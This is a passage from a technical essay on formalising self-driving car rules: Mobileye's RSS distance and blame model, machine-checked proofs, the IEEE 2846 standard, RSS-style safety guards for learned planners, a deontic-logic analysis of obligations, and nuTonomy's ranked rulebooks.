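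Each surrounding car puts an upper limit on a car's acceleration. The car obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others, so the limits cannot contradict each other. If the model also required a car to speed up for a tailgater, a car between a tailgater and a braking car would have two incompatible duties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out this duty for that reason, so conflicts like those in the ambulance example do not arise among their following rules. They also prove that if everyone on the road responds properly, there are no collisions, a result they call "utopia".

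Blame is harder to assign when an obstacle is hidden. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind, whose view was blocked, hits that vehicle. The car behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car ahead was not doing so, but it was not involved in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible in such a case.

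### Checking the proof by machine

The original proofs were done by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) found several problems when they rewrote the basic definitions precisely enough for a theorem prover in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*. The safe distance assumed that each car knows the others' exact speeds at every moment, with no sensor delay. The definition of when danger begins, on which blame depends, gave no answer in one boundary case, though the researchers left open whether that case can arise. They also looked at nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could express the problem.

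Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They modelled two cars in a lane as a loop that repeats any number of times. In each pass, the controller checks the distance and picks any acceleration the rules permit, and the cars then move according to the equations of motion. Strauss and Mitsch proved that no run of the loop contains a collision.

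The key to the proof is a condition that stays true on every pass. With x₁ and x₂ as the positions of the rear and front cars, it is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b_r) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2b_f)

In words, if both cars braked now, the rear one would stop behind the front one. Strauss and Mitsch proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other. They also proved that the safe distances are minimal, meaning that if the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. The formula therefore includes no safety margin, and a cautious developer has to add one by choosing conservative values for its parameters.

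The proof covers only movement along the lane. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement, including the rule about cutting in, to future work. They did not model tyre friction, so the theorem does not cover skidding cars. The theorem also holds for every allowed choice of braking rates, so it supports the 22-metre and 40-metre rules equally.

For engineers, the monitors that Strauss and Mitsch derived from the proved model may be the more practical result. In a simulated test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor flagged the error while a proper response could still have prevented the crash. Other researchers have since analysed the rules in a logic of obligation.

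### Blame and harm

A car can avoid all blame and still hurt people whom a more careful driver would have spared. In one of Mobileye's examples, a pedestrian facing a red light stands at a crossing while a car approaches on green. Under the model, the car may keep its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. On some roads, the car may also drive as if no pedestrian will jump out from behind a parked vehicle.

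Suppose a child runs out 13 metres ahead. A car doing 30 km/h can just stop in time by braking firmly, but one doing 50 km/h is still moving at about 43 km/h when it reaches the child. If the model lets cars assume that no child will appear, neither car is at fault, though the faster one may have killed the child. The fifth rule requires the faster car to brake or swerve if that would avoid the crash, but it applies only once the danger exists, so it doesn't require the car to slow down beforehand.

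Manufacturers have an interest in such a definition. Hasuo writes that unclear liability heavily burdens companies that want to sell self-driving cars, and that RSS offers them a boundary. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicts that its cars would be *responsible* for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human-driven vehicles. Even if that prediction came true, injuries could fall by much less, because the figure excludes every crash for which someone else is responsible under RSS.

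Mobileye's claim that the model agrees with common sense also needs better evidence. A defence of RSS published by TelecomTV went through 37 crash types, which cover 99.4% of some 6 million US crashes, and found none where the model's verdict conflicts with human judgement. But the writer was defending the model and made the comparison without a panel of outsiders. In a stronger test, ordinary people or judges would assign blame in the same cases before seeing the model's answer.

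Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car which guards against everything cannot drive. They give several examples:

- A car that never made anyone else adjust their speed would rarely find a gap big enough for a lane change.
- A car that expected a speeding vehicle behind every building could never pull out of a side road.
- On a motorway, a car doing 30 m/s would have to stay about 45 metres behind the next one, even with braking of 10 m/s², in case a stationary vehicle was hidden in front of it. Drivers commonly keep much less.

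Such a car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Mobileye now makes the same argument about a residential street with parked cars on both sides. The safest system would crawl in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, but no human drives like that, because society accepts some "reasonable risk" so that people can get around.

This is a good argument against zero risk but a weaker defence of any particular level of risk. Drivers' acceptance of a risk does not mean the child on the bike accepts it. Drivers' habits also reflect human limits such as boredom. A computer does not get bored, and could slow down at every parked van with little inconvenience to its passengers. The argument also serves Mobileye's commercial interests, since the 2017 paper is openly concerned with selling millions of cars.

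Blame works better as a minimum standard than as a complete account of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the constraints are for extreme cases and that a good planner should rarely need them. The model allows developers to add other rules, such as slowing down near children, and some later systems rank blame as one rule among several.

According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye's newer safety concept requires the average time between system failures to be at least as good as the figure for human drivers. The system must also take no unreasonable risks, and the provider must disclose what it counts as unreasonable. Mobileye admits that defining this rigorously is one of the difficult parts. Disclosure would at least meet Kulicki's demand of car designers, and with RSS it could be quite specific, because anyone who knows the four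 values behind the following distance can work out how close the car will drive.

### A standard for assumptions

According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Intel offered RSS to the IEEE, an international engineering association, as a starting point for a standard. The project was originally meant to define a formal model for a vehicle's decisions, but the standard it produced in April 2022, IEEE 2846, is more modest. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in a set of driving scenarios, whichever safety model they use, and does not prescribe Mobileye's equations.

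IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides from the working group, illustrates the idea with a person who might leap sideways into the road without warning. The question is whether a driver should allow for this, or only for what experience makes foreseeable. The standard names the kinds of assumption a developer has to make, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but somebody still has to supply the values.

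*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows one way to do this. It uses recordings of real traffic to derive limits on speed and acceleration for four of the standard's scenarios, based on how often each behaviour occurs. Data can show that, say, one driver in a thousand brakes harder than a given rate, but whether a car may ignore that driver is still a decision about acceptable risk.

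The IEEE working group has since issued IEEE 3321-2024, which gives guidance on choosing and validating such values, and completed an amendment to IEEE 2846. The group excludes errors in perception and prediction from IEEE 2846, and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A regulator could use the standard to ask a company which assumptions it made, but not to certify its cars as safe.

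### Checkers around learned planners

RSS was designed to work with any planner, which has become more important as companies switch to planners that learn from data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most published work on such systems improves benchmark scores without providing formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need checks that run while the car is driving.

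Hasuo describes how RSS could provide them, using a design called the simplex architecture. A complex planner drives the car most of the time. A decision module monitors the safe distances, and when the car is about to violate one, it hands control to a much simpler controller that carries out the proper response. Once the distance is safe again, the planner resumes control. Engineers need to verify only the decision module and the simple controller, so the planner can remain a black box. The guarantee covers only scenarios for which someone has written and proved a rule.

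Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a related idea in simulation by attaching a "guard" to a trained driving model, TFv6, without retraining it. The guard reads the model's own object detections, computes an RSS-style stopping distance and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Four further rules cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering.

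They ran the model on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard, but one presented it with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, the guard had these effects:

| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
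| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The car also ran out of time more often, and on familiar routes it did slightly worse with the guard than without. The benchmark's main score, which penalises both crashes and delays, rose only from 79.5 to 80.0. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object that a benchmark should not treat a cautious stop and a collision as the same kind of mistake, differing only in severity. They are surely right when the collision would be with a pedestrian, but a robotaxi that keeps stopping in traffic also causes problems for other people.

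A checker of this kind can reject a plan but cannot produce a better one. When TFv6 steered into the oncoming lane, the guard had no safe command left, so it stopped the car. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that handles this by calling a separate recovery planner when none of the main planner's proposals passes the check.

The guard also depends on what the car perceives, so a pedestrian whom the sensors miss does not trigger a rule. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS and similar methods check distances and speeds, so they do not detect when a language-based planner misreads a navigation instruction. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) addresses a related problem with a monitor that compares the planned trajectory with the model's own description of its intended action.

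Developers can instead build safety into the planner. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) added safety constraints during training and further guidance while the planner generates trajectories, and cut catastrophic failures on one benchmark by 48%. This may produce smoother driving than a guard that intervenes at the last moment. But a separate guard makes it easier to investigate why the car braked, because each of its corrections traces back to a written rule.

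## Testing driving rules with a logic of obligation

A proof that cars following Mobileye's distance rule never collide doesn't show what else the rules oblige or permit a car to do. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) rewrote several of the rules in a logic of obligation and looked for unintended consequences. They also built a model checker for obligations. Their version of the rules leaves out the equations for distance and blame because it concerns the part of the planner that decides whether to change lanes, not the part that calculates the car's movement.

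### Why "always" cannot mean "ought"

The temporal logic operator □, which means "always", cannot also be used to mean "ought", because whatever is always true is true now. If an engineer wrote "the car ought to stay in its lane" as □stay, the formula would imply that the car is in its lane, so no car could ever break the obligation.

The formula also doesn't cover what a car should do after breaking a rule. If the car has drifted out of its lane, □stay contradicts the facts. Any conclusion then follows, as it does from conflicting obligations in standard deontic logic, so the car would be as obliged to speed up as to steer back.

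An engineer could treat □stay as only a test, which a drive can fail without causing a contradiction, and add a second test that requires any car outside its lane to return within two seconds. This works, but someone has to think of every such rule and write it by hand. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want a logic that automatically derives the duty to return to the lane. It should also distinguish four statements that are easy to confuse: the car will change lanes (perhaps because it hits ice), it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes.

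### Obligation on a tree of futures

They chose Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty set out in 2001. It represents time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment of choice, and each complete path is a possible future with a number for its value.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020), an earlier version of the work, has an example about overtaking. A car is behind a slower one and can either stay there or pull out into the oncoming lane. With invented values, the tree might contain five futures:

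| Future | First choice | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | The slow car soon turns off | 10 |
| 2 | Stay | The slow car stays in front | 9 |
| 3 | Pull out | The car is back in its lane after one step | 6 |
| 4 | Pull out | The car is back in its lane after two steps | 5 |
| 5 | Pull out | The car stays out and crashes head-on | 0 |

The logic builds up to obligation through these definitions:

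- An action is the set of futures that are still possible once the car has taken it. Staying is {1, 2} and pulling out is {3, 4, 5}.
- The car sees to it that something happens if it happens in every future that its action leaves open. It does so deliberately if it could also have allowed a future in which the thing does not happen.
- One action dominates another if, whatever other road users do, all its futures are at least as good as all the other's, and the reverse is not true.
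- The car ought to see to it that A if every undominated action guarantees A. The notation is ⊙[α cstit: A], where α is the car and "cstit" stands for "Chellas sees to it that", after the philosopher Brian Chellas.
- The car may see to it that A if it has no obligation to see to it that A is false.

Staying dominates pulling out here, so the car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, it reaches a second moment of choice, where returning {3, 4} dominates staying out {5}, and it then ought to return within two steps. This second rule follows from the values, so nobody had to write it.

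Strangely, the definition makes anything true in both futures 1 and 2 obligatory, whether or not it is the reason for their high values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the motor's energy consumption as an example. By the same reasoning, if the passenger arrives late in both futures, the car ought to make the passenger late.

Because the logic ignores how likely each future is, a single unlikely future can also make an obligation disappear. Suppose that, whatever the other drivers do, staying in the lane carries a tiny risk that a truck hits the car from behind, and that this future has a value of 4. Staying then no longer dominates pulling out, because futures 3 and 4 both have values above 4. Both actions are undominated, so the car has no obligation to stay in its lane.

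The designer therefore makes most of the moral decisions by choosing the car's values. In this logic, an obligation is whatever follows from pursuing those values, so if the designer chooses them badly, the car's obligations will be bad too.

### Two readings of "do not hit someone from behind"

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give two formal versions of Mobileye's first rule. The first says that the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car in front, and the second that it does not *deliberately* hit it. If the brakes fail and a crash is inevitable, the first obligation lapses because no action can guarantee avoiding the crash. The second still holds but is trivially met, since a car with no alternative does not hit the other car deliberately. In 2020 they preferred the second version, to avoid giving the car an impossible duty. By 2021 they had noted that the first lapses by itself.

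The two versions also differ well before a crash is inevitable. Suppose a car is driving three metres behind another at 100 km/h. Whether it crashes depends on what the driver in front does. If none of the car's actions can rule out a crash over the next minute, the first version imposes no obligation for that minute. The second allows the car to keep tailgating, because that does not make a crash certain. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave it to a faster, lower-level controller to prevent the crash. Mobileye's distance formula is much stricter than the logic here, since it would forbid the tailgating.

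Neither version gives the right result for a car whose brakes have failed, which still ought to stop at a stop sign. In Dominance Act Utilitarianism, the car has no such obligation. It even has a formal obligation to drive past the sign, because every available action takes it past.

In a survey of the logic, Shea-Blymyer acknowledges a limitation using a rule for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but any fence must be white. The logic can handle an owner who chooses to put up a fence. But if the fence is unavoidable, having one becomes obligatory, which contradicts the ban on fences. Shea-Blymyer concludes that the logic cannot properly express true moral dilemmas or duties that are impossible to meet. It is best suited to agents that break a rule they could have kept.

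### The skidding car

Mobileye's third rule states that right of way is given, not taken. A natural translation is that each car ought to see to it that it does not proceed unless everyone else yields. In other words, it must ensure that

the car does not proceed, or everyone else yields.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if a car ought to ensure "A or B", and A is false in every possible future, then it ought to ensure B. Suppose a car ought to ensure that either it doesn't proceed into a junction or everyone else yields. If it skids on a wet road and can't avoid proceeding, it follows that the car ought to make everyone else yield. They call this conclusion unreasonable, since the car has no control over the others.

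A car has an obligation under this logic only if its best actions guarantee that the obligation is met. If the other drivers are free not to yield, the original obligation lapses during the skid. The unreasonable duty arises only if a designer requires the rule to hold at every moment, as designers of safety rules usually do.

Their replacement has each car see to it that, if it has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed. This is meant to be more passive, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem, because "if not granted, then does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "is granted or does not proceed". A skidding car cannot satisfy the second half, so by the same proof it ought to ensure that it is granted right of way. Adding the word "deliberately" would help more, because a rule against deliberately taking right of way imposes no obligation on a car that has no choice.

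The formal version also has to prevent a deadlock that the original sentence doesn't address, in which nobody takes or gives right of way and all the cars wait forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add an obligation on the whole group of cars to grant right of way to one of them. This prevents the deadlock in theory, but it doesn't require any particular car to go first. They leave open how a group's obligation should pass down to its members.

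### Vague words and assertive driving

The second rule, against reckless cutting in, was easy to translate because "reckless cut-in" is a basic term in the logic. The formula amounts to "always, no reckless cut-in", so someone still has to define "reckless". Mobileye's equations define it using distances and response times.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set aside two rules as too vague to formalise, one on limited visibility and one on avoiding a crash without causing another. The second is not as vague as they suggest, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define exactly which evasive manoeuvres satisfy it, assuming that the other car carries on as it is. That definition requires positions and accelerations, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had chosen to leave out.

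They also added a sixth rule, not on Mobileye's list, about changing lanes in heavy traffic. It comes from Mobileye's remark that a useful car cannot always wait for a perfect gap. In 2020 they wrote it as an *obligation* not to insist on waiting. In 2021 they changed it to a *permission*, so the car may push in politely but may also wait. A car that holds up traffic by waiting therefore breaks the 2020 rule but not the 2021 one. Mobileye's text supports either reading.

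### Do the rules let a car help cause other people's crashes?

The most serious charge against Mobileye's rules is that they let a car facilitate crashes between others. For example, a car might brake repeatedly for no reason, so that the driver behind brakes too and a third car runs into the second. Or it might dart across two lanes and startle another driver into hitting someone. The argument is roughly this:

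1. Under Mobileye's rules, a car is responsible only for crashes between itself and another road user.
2. The rules therefore permit it not to refrain from facilitating a crash between two other cars. In the logic's terms, it may "refrain from refraining".
3. Refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it.
4. So the rules permit a car to facilitate crashes between others.

Step 3 is a theorem if "refraining" means deliberately not doing something. At any moment, some of the car's actions guarantee the crash and the others do not. If the car deliberately chooses none of the others, it must have chosen an action that guarantees the crash.

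Step 2 is a choice about how to translate Mobileye's rules into logic. The rules don't mention refraining from refraining, and state only that certain crashes are not the car's responsibility. If the lack of a rule against causing a crash counts as permission to cause it, the rules already permit the crash without the theorem. If it only leaves the matter to other rules, such as criminal law or a company's own policy, step 2 is false.

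The formula also fails to capture the word "facilitate". In the formula, the car sees to it that the crash happens, which means that the crash happens whatever anyone else does. But a car that brakes repeatedly does not guarantee a pile-up, since the drivers behind could keep their distance. Mobileye has proved that there are no collisions if everyone responds properly. So as long as the other drivers can still do this, no action that complies with the rules guarantees a crash between them, and the formula describes something that a compliant car can hardly ever do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas are worried about a car that makes a crash more likely, which a logic without probabilities cannot express.

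Their worry is still reasonable, and the rule they set aside as too vague supports it better than the theorem does. In English, "avoid an accident without causing another one" would cover a pile-up behind the car. Under Mobileye's definition, an evasive manoeuvre doesn't cause another accident if the car meets its own duties to each other road user, considered one at a time. A manoeuvre could pass this test and still lead two other cars to collide. Mobileye considers each pair of cars separately partly to keep the computation manageable, and adding a duty to prevent crashes between third parties would make the computation harder.

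### What happens to an obligation that a car puts off

Suppose a car ought to pull over for an ambulance either now or at the next lay-by, and it doesn't pull over now. Most people would say it must then do so at the lay-by.

In Dominance Act Utilitarianism, the remaining duty does not always carry over. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that it does if driving on was one of the car's best options. If driving on was a mistake, the duty may vanish, because the car is now on a branch of the tree where something else could have the highest value. They can restore the duty by requiring the second chance to be optimal wherever the car can still take it, but a designer has to build this requirement into the values.

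### Checking a highway controller

The model checker starts from a weighted automaton, which is a diagram of the car's possible states with a number on each transition between them. It has two steps:

1. For each action available now, compute the best and worst total value that could follow. Discard an action if its best total is lower than another action's worst.
2. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every remaining action guarantees the content of the obligation. If one does not, the car does not have the obligation.

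Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the method gives the right answer. Its running time grows in proportion to

2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|)

where |T| is the size of the automaton, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, c is the cost of finding the best and worst totals, and |φ| is the length of the formula. Large automata are therefore manageable, but long formulas are expensive. Obligations that depend on a condition are harder still, because the checker has to search all paths up to the time by which the condition must be settled. With three transitions out of each state and a limit of 20 steps, there could be about 3.5 billion paths.

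They tried the checker on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Its designer had proved that no cars collide if every car uses it. The checker confirmed that the car can join the highway, can reach its exit within four steps and has at least one future without a collision.

It also found that, in almost every state, the car has no obligation to avoid collisions. This means only that the car cannot guarantee safety by itself, since a reckless driver could always hit it. A regulator who read only the checker's output could easily misunderstand this result.

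Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another driver is determined to be aggressive. At the point next to a possible collision, the results depended on the weights:

| Does the car have ... | Original model | Changed model, yielding valued most | Changed model, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obligation not to collide at the next step? | No | Yes | No |
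| Permission to drive assertively? | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| Permission to drive aggressively? | No | No | Yes |

Here, "assertively" means that the car does not have to make sure it waits for right of way, and "aggressively" means that it may deliberately make sure it does not wait.

Changing a few weights gave the car permission to drive aggressively and removed its obligation not to crash. An engineer tuning the controller for smoother merging could make such a change without noticing, so the checker could be useful during design. Another test concerned an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original model permitted this, but the changed model, whose weights favoured considerate cruising, did not.

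The checker determines which obligations follow from a car's values, but not whether the car will meet them. The controller is also a diagram with only a handful of states, far simpler than a real self-driving car's software.

### Adding probabilities

Later versions of the logic replace dominance with expected value, the average value of an action's futures weighted by their probabilities. The change matters in a standard puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and water is rising. Rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten miners if they are in it and drowns them all if they are not. If the rescuers block neither, nine survive. No option dominates another, so Dominance Act Utilitarianism does not require the rescuers to leave both shafts open. Expected value does require it, because leaving both open saves nine miners, while blocking one saves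 an average of five if the shafts are equally likely.

In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) applies a logic of this kind to the puzzle and proves that the logic is sound and complete. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) make an agent's obligations depend on its beliefs, which suits a car that can't see behind a parked van.

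Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added expected value to their model checker. It can now check a whole policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) as well as the next action. They tested it on a model of a pole balancing on a cart, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds, which is fast enough for design work but far too slow for a moving car.

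They also simulated a drone that carries hazardous medical material to a hospital in high winds. Its rewards favoured the shortest route, which nearly always crossed a children's playground. They gave it an explicit obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%, and adjusted its policy until it complied. Its expected reward fell from 142 to about 120, which shows how much reward the drone gives up to meet the obligation. Someone still has to choose the 75% threshold.

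The original theory would have required this obligation to follow from the drone's rewards, but the designers added it because those rewards led to the wrong behaviour. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) suppose that the obligation comes from a second, hidden reward that nobody writes down. But it may be impossible to build such a reward out of points for individual steps. Designers would then need a logical rule to decide which futures are best, when the theory was supposed to derive such rules from the values. Makarova and Abbas admit that this circularity seems to make the hidden values unnecessary.

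Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet an obligation. They prove only that it finds a policy that no single change of action can improve. In one test on a model with six states, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Obligations in a working planner

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a recent method by Ghosh and Smith that labels actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden instead of deriving obligations from values. The method then applies model checking, with a drone as the test case.

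In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) add written rules to a planner that predicts the results of its actions from camera images. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine squares. The centre square is off limits unless a sign turns green, which makes the ban a defeasible rule. The planner discards any push it predicts would break the rules.

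With this check, the robot kept the law in 64.7% of 400 runs, about six times as often as without it. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision. Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception and prediction, since a robot with perfect information about the cube complied in 93% of runs. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. The errors also triggered duties by mistake. A robot must move its cube out of the forbidden square if it is there, but in 53% of the cases where this duty was triggered, the cube was not in the square.

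Waldner and colleagues then scored the same runs under different readings of the ban on the centre square. The robot complied in 97.8% of runs if the ban applied only to the cube's centre, and only when the cube was at rest. It complied in 65.5% if the ban applied to every part of the cube throughout its path. A rule that a car must not enter an occupied pedestrian crossing is ambiguous in the same way, because a car can stop with its wheels behind the line and its bumper over it.

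## Ranked rules for choosing the least bad outcome

A planner that discards every plan that breaks a rule has nothing left when all the plans break one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner from the self-driving car company nuTonomy that ruled out no outcome. Even when every possible outcome was terrible, the car had to pick the least terrible one.

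They call their specification a rulebook. It has two parts:

- Each rule is a violation measure. It gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and rises as the violation gets worse. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car.
- A priority order ranks the rules. It can give two rules equal rank, and it can leave a pair unranked.

Comfort and journey length can be rules too. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, wherever x does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher one:

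x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

For example, suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car crosses the line.

### Measuring how badly a rule is broken

The simplest rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h gives a drive 0 if it stays below the limit throughout and 1 if it doesn't. Censi and colleagues think this is of little practical use. A car that had to speed for a good reason would have no incentive to speed as little as possible. They suggest measuring the time spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the highest excess speed. The choice can reverse a verdict, as two invented drives show:

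| Violation measure | 10 s at 50 km/h | 2 s at 90 km/h | Better drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any speeding at all | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Time over the limit | 10 | 2 | The one at 90 km/h |
| Time × highest excess | 50 | 90 | The one at 50 km/h |

Whoever writes the violation measure for "keep to the speed limit" must decide whether a short burst of dangerous speed is worse than a longer stretch of mild speeding, because the rule itself doesn't settle this.

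Grading matters even more for collisions with people. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car keeps braking even when it can't stop in time. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 20 km/h has a quarter of the energy it has at 40 km/h.

This measure itself involves moral choices. If it is read as a total, it could give one severe injury the same score as several lighter ones. It also gives equal blows to a child and an adult the same score, although the child may be hurt more.

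### Four ways past an obstacle

The paper's main example has a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. It can stop behind the obstacle (a), squeeze past within the lane (b), cross the lane boundary to leave more room (c), or do the same by a longer route (d). There are four rules, three of them simplified to yes or no:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
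|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked against each other. Trajectory a is worse than all the others because it is the only blocked one. Trajectory c is better than d because they differ only in length.

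But b can't be compared with c. It does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and blockage, the only rule above those two, treats them alike. The same goes for b and d. Adding one priority settles the matter:

| Added priority | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | b, c, d, a |
| Clearance above lane keeping | c, d, b, a |

Censi and colleagues tried both versions on nuTonomy's research platform, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path stayed in the lane under the first version and crossed the boundary under the second.

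### Gaps left on purpose

They deliberately left b and c unranked, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little". A public authority could fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers.

The planner still needs a complete ranking, so developers add priorities until no gaps remain. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that this is always possible without contradicting the original rulebook. In practice, the manufacturer therefore chooses how to fill the gaps. Two cars could both comply with the public rulebook while one passes close to a parked van and the other crosses the line to avoid it, and an oncoming cyclist couldn't tell which to expect. A missing priority is also ambiguous, because it may mean that either choice is acceptable or that nobody thought about the question.

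Developers may change a rulebook in three ways:

- They can add a priority between two rules.
- They can merge two rules of equal rank into one, for instance by a weighted sum.
- They can add a new rule below all the others.

Censi and colleagues prove that if one outcome was strictly better than another before any of these operations, it still is afterwards. A manufacturer could therefore extend a regulator's rulebook many times, and the regulator would know that its strict rankings of outcomes still held.

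The guarantee covers new rules only if they are added at the very bottom of the ranking. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each region adds local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. If a country wanted its local rule to outrank an international one, the theorem would not apply, and the new rule could overturn old verdicts. The theorem also means that a manufacturer can't use these operations to correct a bad verdict in the original rulebook.

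The second operation explains why the formalism distinguishes rules of equal rank from rules with no ranking between them. Both kinds of pair work the same way when the planner compares two outcomes, but they allow a developer to make different changes later. The developer may merge two rules of equal rank using weights, or place one of two unranked rules above the other.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, dropped unranked pairs, so any two rules are either ranked or equal. Their controller tries to satisfy every rule and, if it can't, relaxes them from the lowest priority upwards. They also use the method to judge a drive afterwards, and fail it if they can find another trajectory that breaks the rules less. A regulator might like such a clear test, but the assessor knows how everyone else moved, which the car did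 not know at the time. A car could therefore fail because it didn't predict those movements.

### A slower crash or a blameless one

In one of the paper's experiments, the car can't avoid a crash. Censi and colleagues fed the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was correctly in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h) and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it couldn't have stopped in time even if the other vehicles had been standing still.

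The violation measure was the car's expected speed at impact. They compared two rulebooks:

- If all collisions count alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane. The swerve gives it more distance to brake, so it hits more slowly.
- If collisions for which the car is at fault rank above those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

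There is a good case for staying in lane. Swerving would move the danger from the person who created it to the driver in the opposite lane, who has done nothing wrong. Drivers also need to be able to rely on oncoming cars to stay on their own side.

But a crash can also hurt passengers, and only drivers can be at fault. The wrong-way driver may have a child in the back seat, and the self-driving car's own passengers are in the faster crash too. The car's manufacturer, like Mobileye, also has a financial reason to prefer crashes in which the car is not at fault. Censi and colleagues call this rulebook "liability-aware" and state that it fully captures Mobileye's concept. That seems too strong, because the rulebook depends on a separate judgment of who is at fault, which Mobileye's equations are meant to provide.

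In this experiment the choice probably makes little difference to anyone's injuries. If the car braked in a straight line, it would hit the wrong-way vehicle at about 4.1 metres per second. If swerving gave it an extra half metre, the impact speed would fall to about 3.8. Many people would accept the slightly faster impact to spare a bystander. The ranking ignores the size of the difference, so it would also make the car choose a head-on crash at motorway speed over scraping an innocent driver's door at walking pace.

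Designers could express a more moderate view by putting a rule against serious injury at the top of the rulebook and ranking fault below it. Blame would then decide only between crashes that were equally bad under the injury rule. Designers could also question the set-up, since the dilemma exists only because of the limit on braking. With emergency braking of 8 m/s², the car would stop about five metres short of both vehicles.

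Censi and colleagues don't think engineers should settle such questions. They want the priorities on safety and liability to become part of national and global regulations after an informed public debate. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other main groups of rules as open for discussion.

The number of rules makes such a debate harder. nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. That makes 19,900 pairs of rules. The researchers propose sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which would make only 66 pairs of groups, and a public consultation could perhaps deal with that many.

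### When a tiny gain outweighs any loss

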